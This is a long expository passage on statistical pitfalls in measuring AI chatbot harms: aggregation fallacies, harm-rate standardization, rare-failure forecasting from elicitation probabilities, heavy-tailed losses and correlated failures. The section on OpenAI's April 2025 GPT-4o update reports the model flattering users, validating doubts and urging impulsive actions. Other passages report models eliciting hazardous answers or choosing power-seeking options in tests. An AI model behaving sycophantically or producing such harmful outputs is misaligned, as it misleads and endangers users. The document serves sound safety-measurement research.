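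The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh gave another example in a commentary on the reanalysis. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with more Black residents, even though Black people were less likely to vote for him. White people in those regions must have been more likely to support him than white people elsewhere. The regional figures are therefore informative about how white voters responded to their surroundings, although they are misleading about how Black people voted.

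*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that individual-level associations are inherently closer to the truth than group-level ones. People who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their health. If a company launches a chatbot in one region first for technical reasons, comparing regions could be more informative than comparing users with non-users.

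### The ecological fallacy, the atomistic fallacy and Simpson's paradox

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups. An example is concluding from Robinson's state figures that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. The *atomistic fallacy* is the reverse inference, from individuals to groups. Someone who knew only that immigrants were less literate might wrongly predict more illiteracy in states with more immigrants.

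In *Simpson's paradox*, a comparison reverses when an analyst pools or separates the same cases. A hospital might have a higher survival rate than its rival for both mild and severe cases, yet a lower rate overall because a larger share of its cases are severe. The unit of analysis is always the patient, and both sets of rates are correct. It is a mistake, however, to use the pooled rates to decide which hospital treats a given patient better.

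Because aggregation usually starts from single conversations, its main risk is the atomistic fallacy, which is assuming that a pattern among individuals also holds among groups. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of user vulnerability in a Claude conversation were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential. This does not imply that products with more vulnerable users have higher rates. For example, a general chatbot might have vulnerable users in 3% of its conversations, with a harm rate of 10% in those conversations and 0.5% in the rest. A crisis-support chatbot might have vulnerable users in 30% of its conversations, but harm rates of only 1% and 0.1% because its developers trained it for those users. Vulnerable users fare worse than others on both products, yet the overall harm rate is 0.79% on the general chatbot and 0.37% on the crisis-support chatbot.

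Harmful conversations can be added up without committing a fallacy. The error occurs when someone uses a pattern among those conversations to predict how products or countries differ, or what will happen as a whole society takes up AI.

Comparisons between individuals can also miss changes that affect everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a harmless example in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said he had noticed people picking up ChatGPT's writing style, including its frequent em dashes (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). If non-users pick up the habit from users, comparing the two groups would show little difference even though everyone's writing had changed.

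Drawing conclusions about individual users from a population figure risks the ecological fallacy. Sharma and colleagues found that high-risk topics tended to be more popular in months when those topics also had higher rates of disempowerment potential. One explanation is that users like such conversations, but the researchers caution that other factors could produce the same monthly pattern. They also found that individual conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is more direct evidence that users like them, but it can't show whether the same users would have preferred a different reply. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had visibly acted against their own values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret.

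The same problem arises when differences between people are used to infer how one person changes from day to day or week to week. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) notes that much of the evidence linking anxiety with depression comes from questioning many people once. That evidence doesn't show that the two rise and fall together in each person. Similarly, even if heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, a given user may not feel lonelier in weeks of heavier use.

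### When the traffic mix changes

A chatbot's overall harm rate depends on its *traffic mix*, the shares of its use that go to different topics, users or settings. Suppose a chatbot has two uses, and the company improves both from one year to the next.

| | Share, year 1 | Harm rate, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Harm rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 0.5% | 70% | 0.45% |
| Personal advice | 20% | 8% | 30% | 7.2% |
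| Overall | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 2.5% |

The chatbot's harm rate falls by a tenth for each purpose, but its overall harm rate rises by nearly a quarter because people use it more for the riskier purpose. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. A headline based on the overall rate would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had become more harmful.

*Standardization* repairs the comparison by applying both years' rates to the same mix. With the first year's mix, the second year's rate is

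0.80 × 0.45% + 0.20 × 7.2% = 1.8%,

a fall of a tenth from 2.0%. With the second year's mix, the rates are 2.75% and 2.475%, again a fall of a tenth.

An analyst can also split the change into two parts. If wₖ is the share of topic k and rₖ its harm rate, and a prime marks the second year, then

change = Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)·rₖ + Σ w′ₖ·(r′ₖ − rₖ).

Here the shift in mix adds 0.75 percentage points and the better replies subtract 0.275, for a net rise of 0.475. Changing the rates first would split the same rise into +0.675 from the mix and −0.20 from the replies, so a report should state which order it used.

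The standardized rate is the better guide to whether the chatbot's replies improved. A company deciding how many crisis specialists to hire needs the unstandardized rate, because with a million conversations a year, the expected number of harmful conversations rises from 20,000 to 24,750.

The choice of mix matters when the topics' rates move in opposite directions. If the coding rate had doubled to 1% while the advice rate fell to 7.2%, the standardized rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.24% with the first year's mix. With equal shares of coding and advice, it would fall from 4.25% to 4.1%. A company could choose whichever mix made its product look better, so it should set the mix in advance or publish the rate for each topic.

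The gap between topics in this example is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential ranged from under 1% for software development to about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness, and also about 5% for society and culture.

Standardizing by topic removes only the differences that the topics capture. Suppose that half of the advice conversations are everyday questions with a harm rate of 2% and half are crises with a rate of 14%. Together they give the 8% in the example. If both rates fell by a tenth but crises grew to 65% of advice conversations, the overall rate for advice would still rise to 8.8%. A similar shift towards more serious conversations could explain part of the rise within high-risk topics in Claude's feedback data.

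### From Claude's rate to 76,000 conversations a day

Applying Claude's rate to another chatbot raises the same problem, because the mix of traffic can differ as much between products as between years. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

The researchers call 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. This is reasonable for volume, since one conversation per user per week would make about 114 million a day. But it does not make 76,000 a conservative estimate for ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's rate could be lower than Claude's. The researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers because models respond differently to the same request and attract different users.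 Claude's rate is itself an average over several models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling about 60% of the conversations.

The traffic mix alone could change the result considerably. Suppose none of Claude's severe cases came from software conversations, which made up about 40% of its traffic. The rate in the other 60% would then be about 0.127%. A chatbot with the same rate outside software would have 114,000 severe conversations a day if software made up 10% of its use, and 38,000 if it made up 70%. If its model were also half or twice as likely as Claude to endorse a delusion, the range would widen to between 19,000 and 228,000.

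The calculation does support the weaker claim that, at 100 million conversations a day, a harm that appears in fewer than one in a thousand can still occur thousands of times daily. If the other chatbot's true rate were only a tenth of Claude's reported rate, whether because of safer replies, a different mix of conversations or false flags in the original study, it would still have 7,600 severe conversations a day. The paper's conclusion mentions only "thousands" of potentially disempowering interactions, which is much easier to defend than 76,000.

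Other companies could replace this extrapolation with measurements of their own traffic. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that others could compare providers. If two companies graded random samples of their conversations and published rates by topic, readers could standardize the rates to a common mix of topics. Readers would still need to know how often the grader was wrong on each company's conversations.

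### Altman's estimate of suicides among ChatGPT users

In the Carlson interview, as transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. About 1,500 of the people who die each week would then be ChatGPT users, "assuming this is right". He added that they had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that "we probably didn't save their lives".

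The worldwide figure is roughly correct. Fortune (2025) cites World Health Organization data of about 720,000 suicides a year, or 13,800 a week, and 10% of the weekly figure is about 1,400. The larger uncertainty is whether ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. As with Robinson's state totals, the number of users and the number of deaths do not determine how many people belong to both groups. In principle, ChatGPT users could account for anywhere from none of the deaths to all of them.

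Let u be the share of the world that uses ChatGPT and R the suicide rate of users divided by that of non-users. The share of suicides that occur among users is

uR / (uR + 1 − u).

If u is 10%, this gives about 1,400 deaths a week when R is 1, about 730 when users have half the rate of non-users, and about 2,500 when they have twice the rate. Users' rate could be lower if they are richer or healthier on average, or higher if people in distress are especially likely to seek out a chatbot.

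Standardization could improve the estimate. Suicide rates vary by age, sex and country, so OpenAI could apply the rate for each group to the number of its users in that group. This would still assume that users have the same risk as other people of their age, sex and country. To test that assumption, researchers would need to link user records to death records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

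Altman then infers that the people who died had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT. This needs separate evidence, because some of them might have used it only for homework or recipes. Dividing 1,400 deaths by the roughly 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent does not give a flagged user's chance of dying, because nobody has shown how many of the people who died were among those users.

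The estimate also cannot show whether ChatGPT causes or prevents suicides. The same calculation would give 1,400 deaths a week among users of any product used by a tenth of the world's population, such as a weather app. The figure rises as more people use ChatGPT, even if nobody's risk changes. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the world's population, so the method would give roughly 2,000 deaths a week. The count of deaths leaves out people whom a conversation helped to stay alive.

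The estimate still gives OpenAI reason to prepare for users in crisis. ChatGPT users would account for fewer than 100 of the weekly deaths only if their suicide rate were about a fifteenth of everyone else's, which is very unlikely for such a large and varied group. OpenAI can therefore safely assume that some of its users are close to suicide each week, and train its models to respond well to them, without knowing whether the number who die is closer to 700 or 2,500.

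## Rare failures and extreme losses

A developer often has to judge the risk of a failure that testing has never produced, such as a chatbot disclosing a whole customer database. A clean test record is evidence that the failure is rare, but it may not be rare enough for a service that answers a billion queries.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on each query with probability p. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a high p makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record is only 5%:

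(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 3 million failures.

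The rule assumes that the testers drew their queries at random from real use and would have recognized every failure. If their judge catches only a fifth of failures, the limit is five times as high, or 1.5%. Having many similar queries also raises the limit, because they provide less information than independent ones.

The limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose testers run 1,000 separate tests for each of ten kinds of harm and find none. Adding the ten 0.3% limits gives a total rate of 3%. But if every kind of harm occurred at 0.3%, the chance of finding no harm in any of the tests would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The 95% limit on the sum of the ten rates is only 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*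 also objects that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

Bayesian methods can include what the developer knew before testing. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000, and the developer expresses this as a Beta(1, 9,999) distribution. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected rate is 1 in 11,000, or about 91,000 failures in a billion queries. This is far below 3 million, but nearly all the information comes from the earlier models, because a thousand tests provide little evidence about a failure this rare.

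### The expected number of failures and the chance of any

Over N queries, the expected number of failures is Np. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

With a failure rate of one in a million and a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. The average is still 1 because the 26% chance of two or more failures offsets the 37% chance of none.

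| Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The two figures are nearly equal when both are small, so they are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates them in a footnote for an expected count of 1, where the approximation no longer works.

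A company budgeting for wrong refunds needs to know how many to expect. When a single failure would be disastrous, the chance of at least one matters more. For the same expected number of failures, that chance can be lower if failures tend to occur together. If failures are independent, keeping the chance below 1% over a billion queries requires a failure rate below about 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

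### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that received a safe answer might receive a harmful one once in 100 attempts or once in a billion. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. It measures how close the query came to causing a failure, which a pass-or-fail result does not.

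Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to define three measures of risk. The table shows these measures for two invented services with 10,000 queries each. On Service A, one query has an elicitation probability of 20%, another 99 have 0.1%, and the rest have zero. On Service B, every query has 0.03%.

| Measure | Definition | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest pᵢ | 20% | 0.03% |
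| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries with pᵢ above a threshold, here 10% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of any failure if each query gets one answer | 28% | 95% |

Blocking the worst query would lower Service A's aggregate risk to about 9%. Service B has no especially dangerous query to block, yet it will almost certainly fail at least once. Jones and colleagues also found cases in their experiments where aggregate risk was high although no single query was very risky.

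Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the riskiest ones in a large deployment may be too rare to appear in a test. The *Gumbel-tail method* extrapolates to them in four steps:

1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of queries that score at least that high. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
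3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n. The line gives a score of ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the line is approximately straight.

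On such a line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another fall of a third gives 2.67, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%. For one in 100,000, the forecast is 1.7%. A developer could make this forecast without seeing any harmful answers.

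### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for hazardous information. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The method fits a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

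| | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries, average error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, highlights a better result of 86% for forecasts extrapolating from about 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Some of these misses hardly matter. The study includes probabilities as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and forecasting 10⁻³⁰ when the true risk is 10⁻²⁵ has no practical consequence. But about a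 third of the forecasts were too low, so they aren't reliable upper limits.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer, which can be calculated without sampling. A model can word the same information in many ways, so the probability of a harmful answer in any wording is higher. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

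The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no test query had exceeded 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was smaller in these cases, which are the ones where developers most need a forecast.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt. Someone who rewrites a request after each refusal violates both assumptions. Jones and colleagues also never forecast beyond 1,000 times the number of test queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and although they expect the method to extend to such scales, they had no data to check it.

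### Estimating the risk of one query

The forecast depends on measuring small elicitation probabilities, which can take many samples. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with a single answer built by always choosing the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
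|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 safe answers, 63% of perfectly safe requests would have at least one false flag. The judge probably made fewer mistakes than this, at least on Olmo's answers, because one false flag in 50,000 would account for all of Olmo's 17.9%. False flags at that rate would explain less than half of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

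*Importance sampling* needs fewer samples. It draws answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, Q(x) the probability that the second model does, and h(x) 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

elicitation probability = average of h(x)·P(x)/Q(x) over answers drawn from the second model.

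Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the second, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the second. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 50 will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

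Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference values came from only 10,000 ordinary samples. If the probability of a harmful answer were 1 in 10,000, those samples would contain just one on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights. If the second model rarely gives a type of harmful answer that the original gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

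Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measured failure rates for blends of a model and a less safe variant, then extrapolated the trend to estimate the original model's failure rate. The 30-fold reduction applies to identifying which requests produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 samples. A method can do this well and still misjudge the probability of a harmful answer. They tested the method on one small model.

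Even an exact elicitation probability applies only to one wording. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probabilities often changed by several powers of ten, in one case rising from 0.02% to 45%. They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risks among the rest, with good results. But they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The test therefore gives little indication of how well forecasts would work for a new kind of request.

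### Why a forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show mathematically where the Gumbel-tail method's errors come from. For the highest score in a deployment,

forecast − actual score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

| Term | Source of the error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | By chance, the highest scores are higher or lower than their ranks suggest | Too high on average when fitting ten points |
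| Curvature | The true relation bends away from the straight line | Too high if the tail is thinner than the line implies, too low if it is heavier |
| Occupancy | The deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks | Too low |

The formula omits a remainder that is small for some distributions but as large as the rank term for others. Only the scale of the rank term varies between models. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, calls the upward bias the safer direction to err, but the occupancy term can outweigh that bias.

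In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. A test set of 96 grids usually had none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three on average. A line fitted to grids without traps cannot predict how badly the agent does on grids with them.

Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real users' messages. They took toxic messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations and scored the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low, perhaps because a model had written their queries from a common set of instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than messages from real people.

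Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, making typical errors roughly four to eight times smaller. But training only for accurate forecasts can be dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a model revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by blocking changes that would raise a query's risk.

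Training still requires examples of the rare, risky queries. The rule of three also applies to test sets. A random sample of 1,000 queries could contain no example of a kind that makes up 0.3% of traffic, which is 3 million of every billion queries.

### When a few losses make up most of the total

Some failures also do far more damage than others. A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than exponentially as the size grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution,

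P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. The average loss is

m + ∫ₘ^∞ (m/x)^α dx = αm/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1.

Suppose a chatbot's errors cost at least €100 each and α is 1.15, so that a fifth of cases account for about four fifths of the total loss. The average loss is €767, but half of all losses are below €183. As *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) points out, with this α more than 90% of cases have losses below the true average.

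A sample average is therefore likely to be too low. One loss in 1,000 exceeds about €40,600, and losses above that size contribute 41% of the true average. A random sample of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of these large losses, and such samples average only about €456. Some other samples contain a very large loss, which makes their average much too high. A company's past average is not a safe forecast if the company has not yet had a very large loss.

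If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. With α at 0.74, a loss ten times as large is only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes more to the total than the range below it. The sample average does not converge as the sample grows. Real losses have a limit, since a company cannot lose more than it has, but the average then depends heavily on that limit. If losses start at €100 and an insurer pays at most €1 million for each, its average payment is about €3,900. With a cap of €1 billion, it is about €25,000.

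Researchers face the same problem with war deaths. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) set an upper limit on the deaths in one conflict, fitted a curve to the tail and calculated the average from the curve. With the lower of its cut-offs for a large conflict, this average was almost three times the sample average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the ratio between three and four and estimates that 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below the true average. These corrections assume that the fitted curve holds for wars larger than any on record.

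### Reporting the tail instead of the average

*Value at risk* at the 95% level is the loss that 95% of cases do not exceed. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the example with an average of €767, value at risk is about €1,350 and expected shortfall about €10,400. If every loss above €1 million became ten times as large, expected shortfall would rise but value at risk would not change. However, because expected shortfall is also an average, it is just as hard to estimate from a small sample as the overall average, and it is infinite whenever the overall average is.

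*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) proposes expected shortfall as the main measure for comparing chatbots. Eleven models answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and model judges scored the answers for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. The study combines these scores on a logarithmic scale that gives extra weight to high scores.

| Model | Average | Average of the worst 5% | Share of the total from the worst 5% |
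|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

The overall results from Abhishek and colleagues only weakly support their claim that averages hide large differences in the tail. Ranking the eleven models by the worst 5% instead of the average changes the order of just one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among models whose averages differ by less than 10%, the tail figures differ by at most 13%. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives a better reason to look at the tail. For the model with the lowest average, about 45 prompts account for more than half of the total score, so its developer would learn more from reading the answers to those prompts than from the average.

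*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports percentiles, up to the 99th, of the estimated probability of harm across 700 harmful prompts, and the share of prompts above a fixed threshold. Only seven prompts lie above the 99th percentile, so a few unusual ones could move it considerably. In both studies, the tail is the highest scores on a chosen set of prompts. Abhishek and colleagues state that their measure does not estimate rates of harm in the world.

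### Evidence on the size of AI losses

Two models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how often they make severe errors. The most detailed data on severity concern factual errors and come from *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), in which model judges graded 21 open models' answers to 10,000 questions from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the questions. But on curves fitted to their more serious errors, errors became about 13 times rarer with each extra point of severity for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek.

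The fitted curves depend on the details of the scale. Merging its levels into five nearly erased the original ranking of the models. A pure power law (Pareto) was not the best fit for any model, and a scale that stops at 4 cannot show whether real-world losses have a heavy tail. Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. A company that tests mostly easy questions could also underestimate severe errors.

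Records of real incidents are least reliable for the worst cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined a database that rates 96% of incidents with self-driving vehicles as negligible or minor and none as severe, although it covers a period with known deaths. Giudici and colleagues note that severity scores in such databases are often noisy or missing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses losses from cyberattacks and software failures to check whether its assumed loss sizes are plausible, but not to estimate how often AI agents will cause insurance claims.

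Cyber insurance claims give some idea of what AI losses might look like. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find over 150 events in claims from 2020 to 2024 that each affected at least two organizations. The number of victims per event was consistent with a power law in which raising the minimum number of victims tenfold makes events 5.5 times as rare. This corresponds to α = 0.74 in the Pareto formula above. (They report 1.74 because they write the law for the density instead of the chance of exceeding a size.) If this power law held at all sizes, the average number of victims would be infinite.

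The pure power law may not be the right model, because a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off fitted the data about as well. Both alternatives have finite averages. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years. When they refitted the law to resampled data, that estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years. An insurer could not price such an event with much confidence, and AI failures may not follow the same pattern.

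*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses appeared to grow. The examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to a lawsuit over false statements that allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control extreme risks, but they say the incident data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

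Larger record losses are weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. The incident index that Trout and colleagues use roughly doubled in each of the two years. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.15, four times as many incidents would raise the typical largest loss by a factor of about 3.3 with no change in the distribution. Losses in their examples grew much more than that, but the examples are a handful of prominent cases, and some of the amounts are claims that courts have yet to decide.

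Given such data, the advice in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is sensible. It allows a company to use expected shortfall only where the company can defend its estimate of the loss distribution, and otherwise recommends reporting bounds and stress scenarios. For example, the insurer could calculate what it would owe if its chatbot disclosed every customer's records, and whether it would remain solvent after paying, without claiming to know the probability of such a disclosure.

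## Failures with a shared cause and the risk to an organization

A single conversation could disclose every customer's records. A company can also lose a great deal through thousands of small errors in the same week, because conversations with one model do not fail independently. They share the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. They usually also share a system prompt (the standing instructions the operator adds to every conversation) and the documents the chatbot uses to look up facts. An update can change any of these for everyone at once.

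A *shared-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes many interactions fail. If an insurer loads last year's policy terms into its chatbot, every customer who asks about hotel cover may get a wrong answer until somebody notices. Munich Re, a reinsurer that also insures AI products, calls AI "systematic" because it repeats a mistake until people find and correct it.

### How correlation widens the range of outcomes

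Correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but increases the variance. If each of N conversations fails with probability p and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The derivation is the same as for the design effect, with σ² = p(1 − p) and all the conversations in one cluster instead of one cluster per user. Because N is now so large, even a tiny correlation matters. For a million conversations with a failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number of failures is always 1,000, but the standard deviation changes greatly:

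| Correlation between failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.00001 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 318 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,161 |

Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.001 by comparing pairs of conversations, because one failure raises the chance that another given conversation fails only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Having more conversations doesn't make the number of failures more predictable either when failures are correlated. If failures are independent, going from one million to 100 million conversations cuts the standard deviation from about 3% of the expected count to 0.3%, but if the correlation between failures (ρ) is 0.001, it stays at about 100%.

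To see where such a correlation could come from, suppose the failure rate itself varies from month to month, and conversations are independent once we know that month's rate. Then

ρ = (variance of the monthly rate) / [p(1 − p)].

Two services with very different failure patterns can have the same ρ. Service A has no failures in half of all months and 2,000 in the other half. Service B has about 900 failures in 99 months out of 100 and about 10,950 in the remaining one, after a faulty update. Both average 1,000 failures a month with a standard deviation of 1,000. A complaints team that can handle 3,000 cases a month would always keep up with Service A but would occasionally get far more cases from Service B than it could handle.

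Scoring more conversations from one month doesn't reveal this risk, because they all share that month's failure rate and so provide only one observation of how the rate varies. A company that ran Service B for ten years would still have a 30% chance of never seeing a bad month (0.99¹²⁰).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

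OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. During the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

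Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A deployment test for sycophancy | None existed |

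OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

A larger trial would not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring approval, and people often approve of flattery. With more users in its A/B test, OpenAI could have become more confident in the wrong conclusion. Similarly, the study of Claude conversations found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. A fault that affects every conversation is easy to find if somebody measures it. If an update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 1% to 10%, a judge looking for sycophancy would find about 20 among 200 replies instead of about 2.

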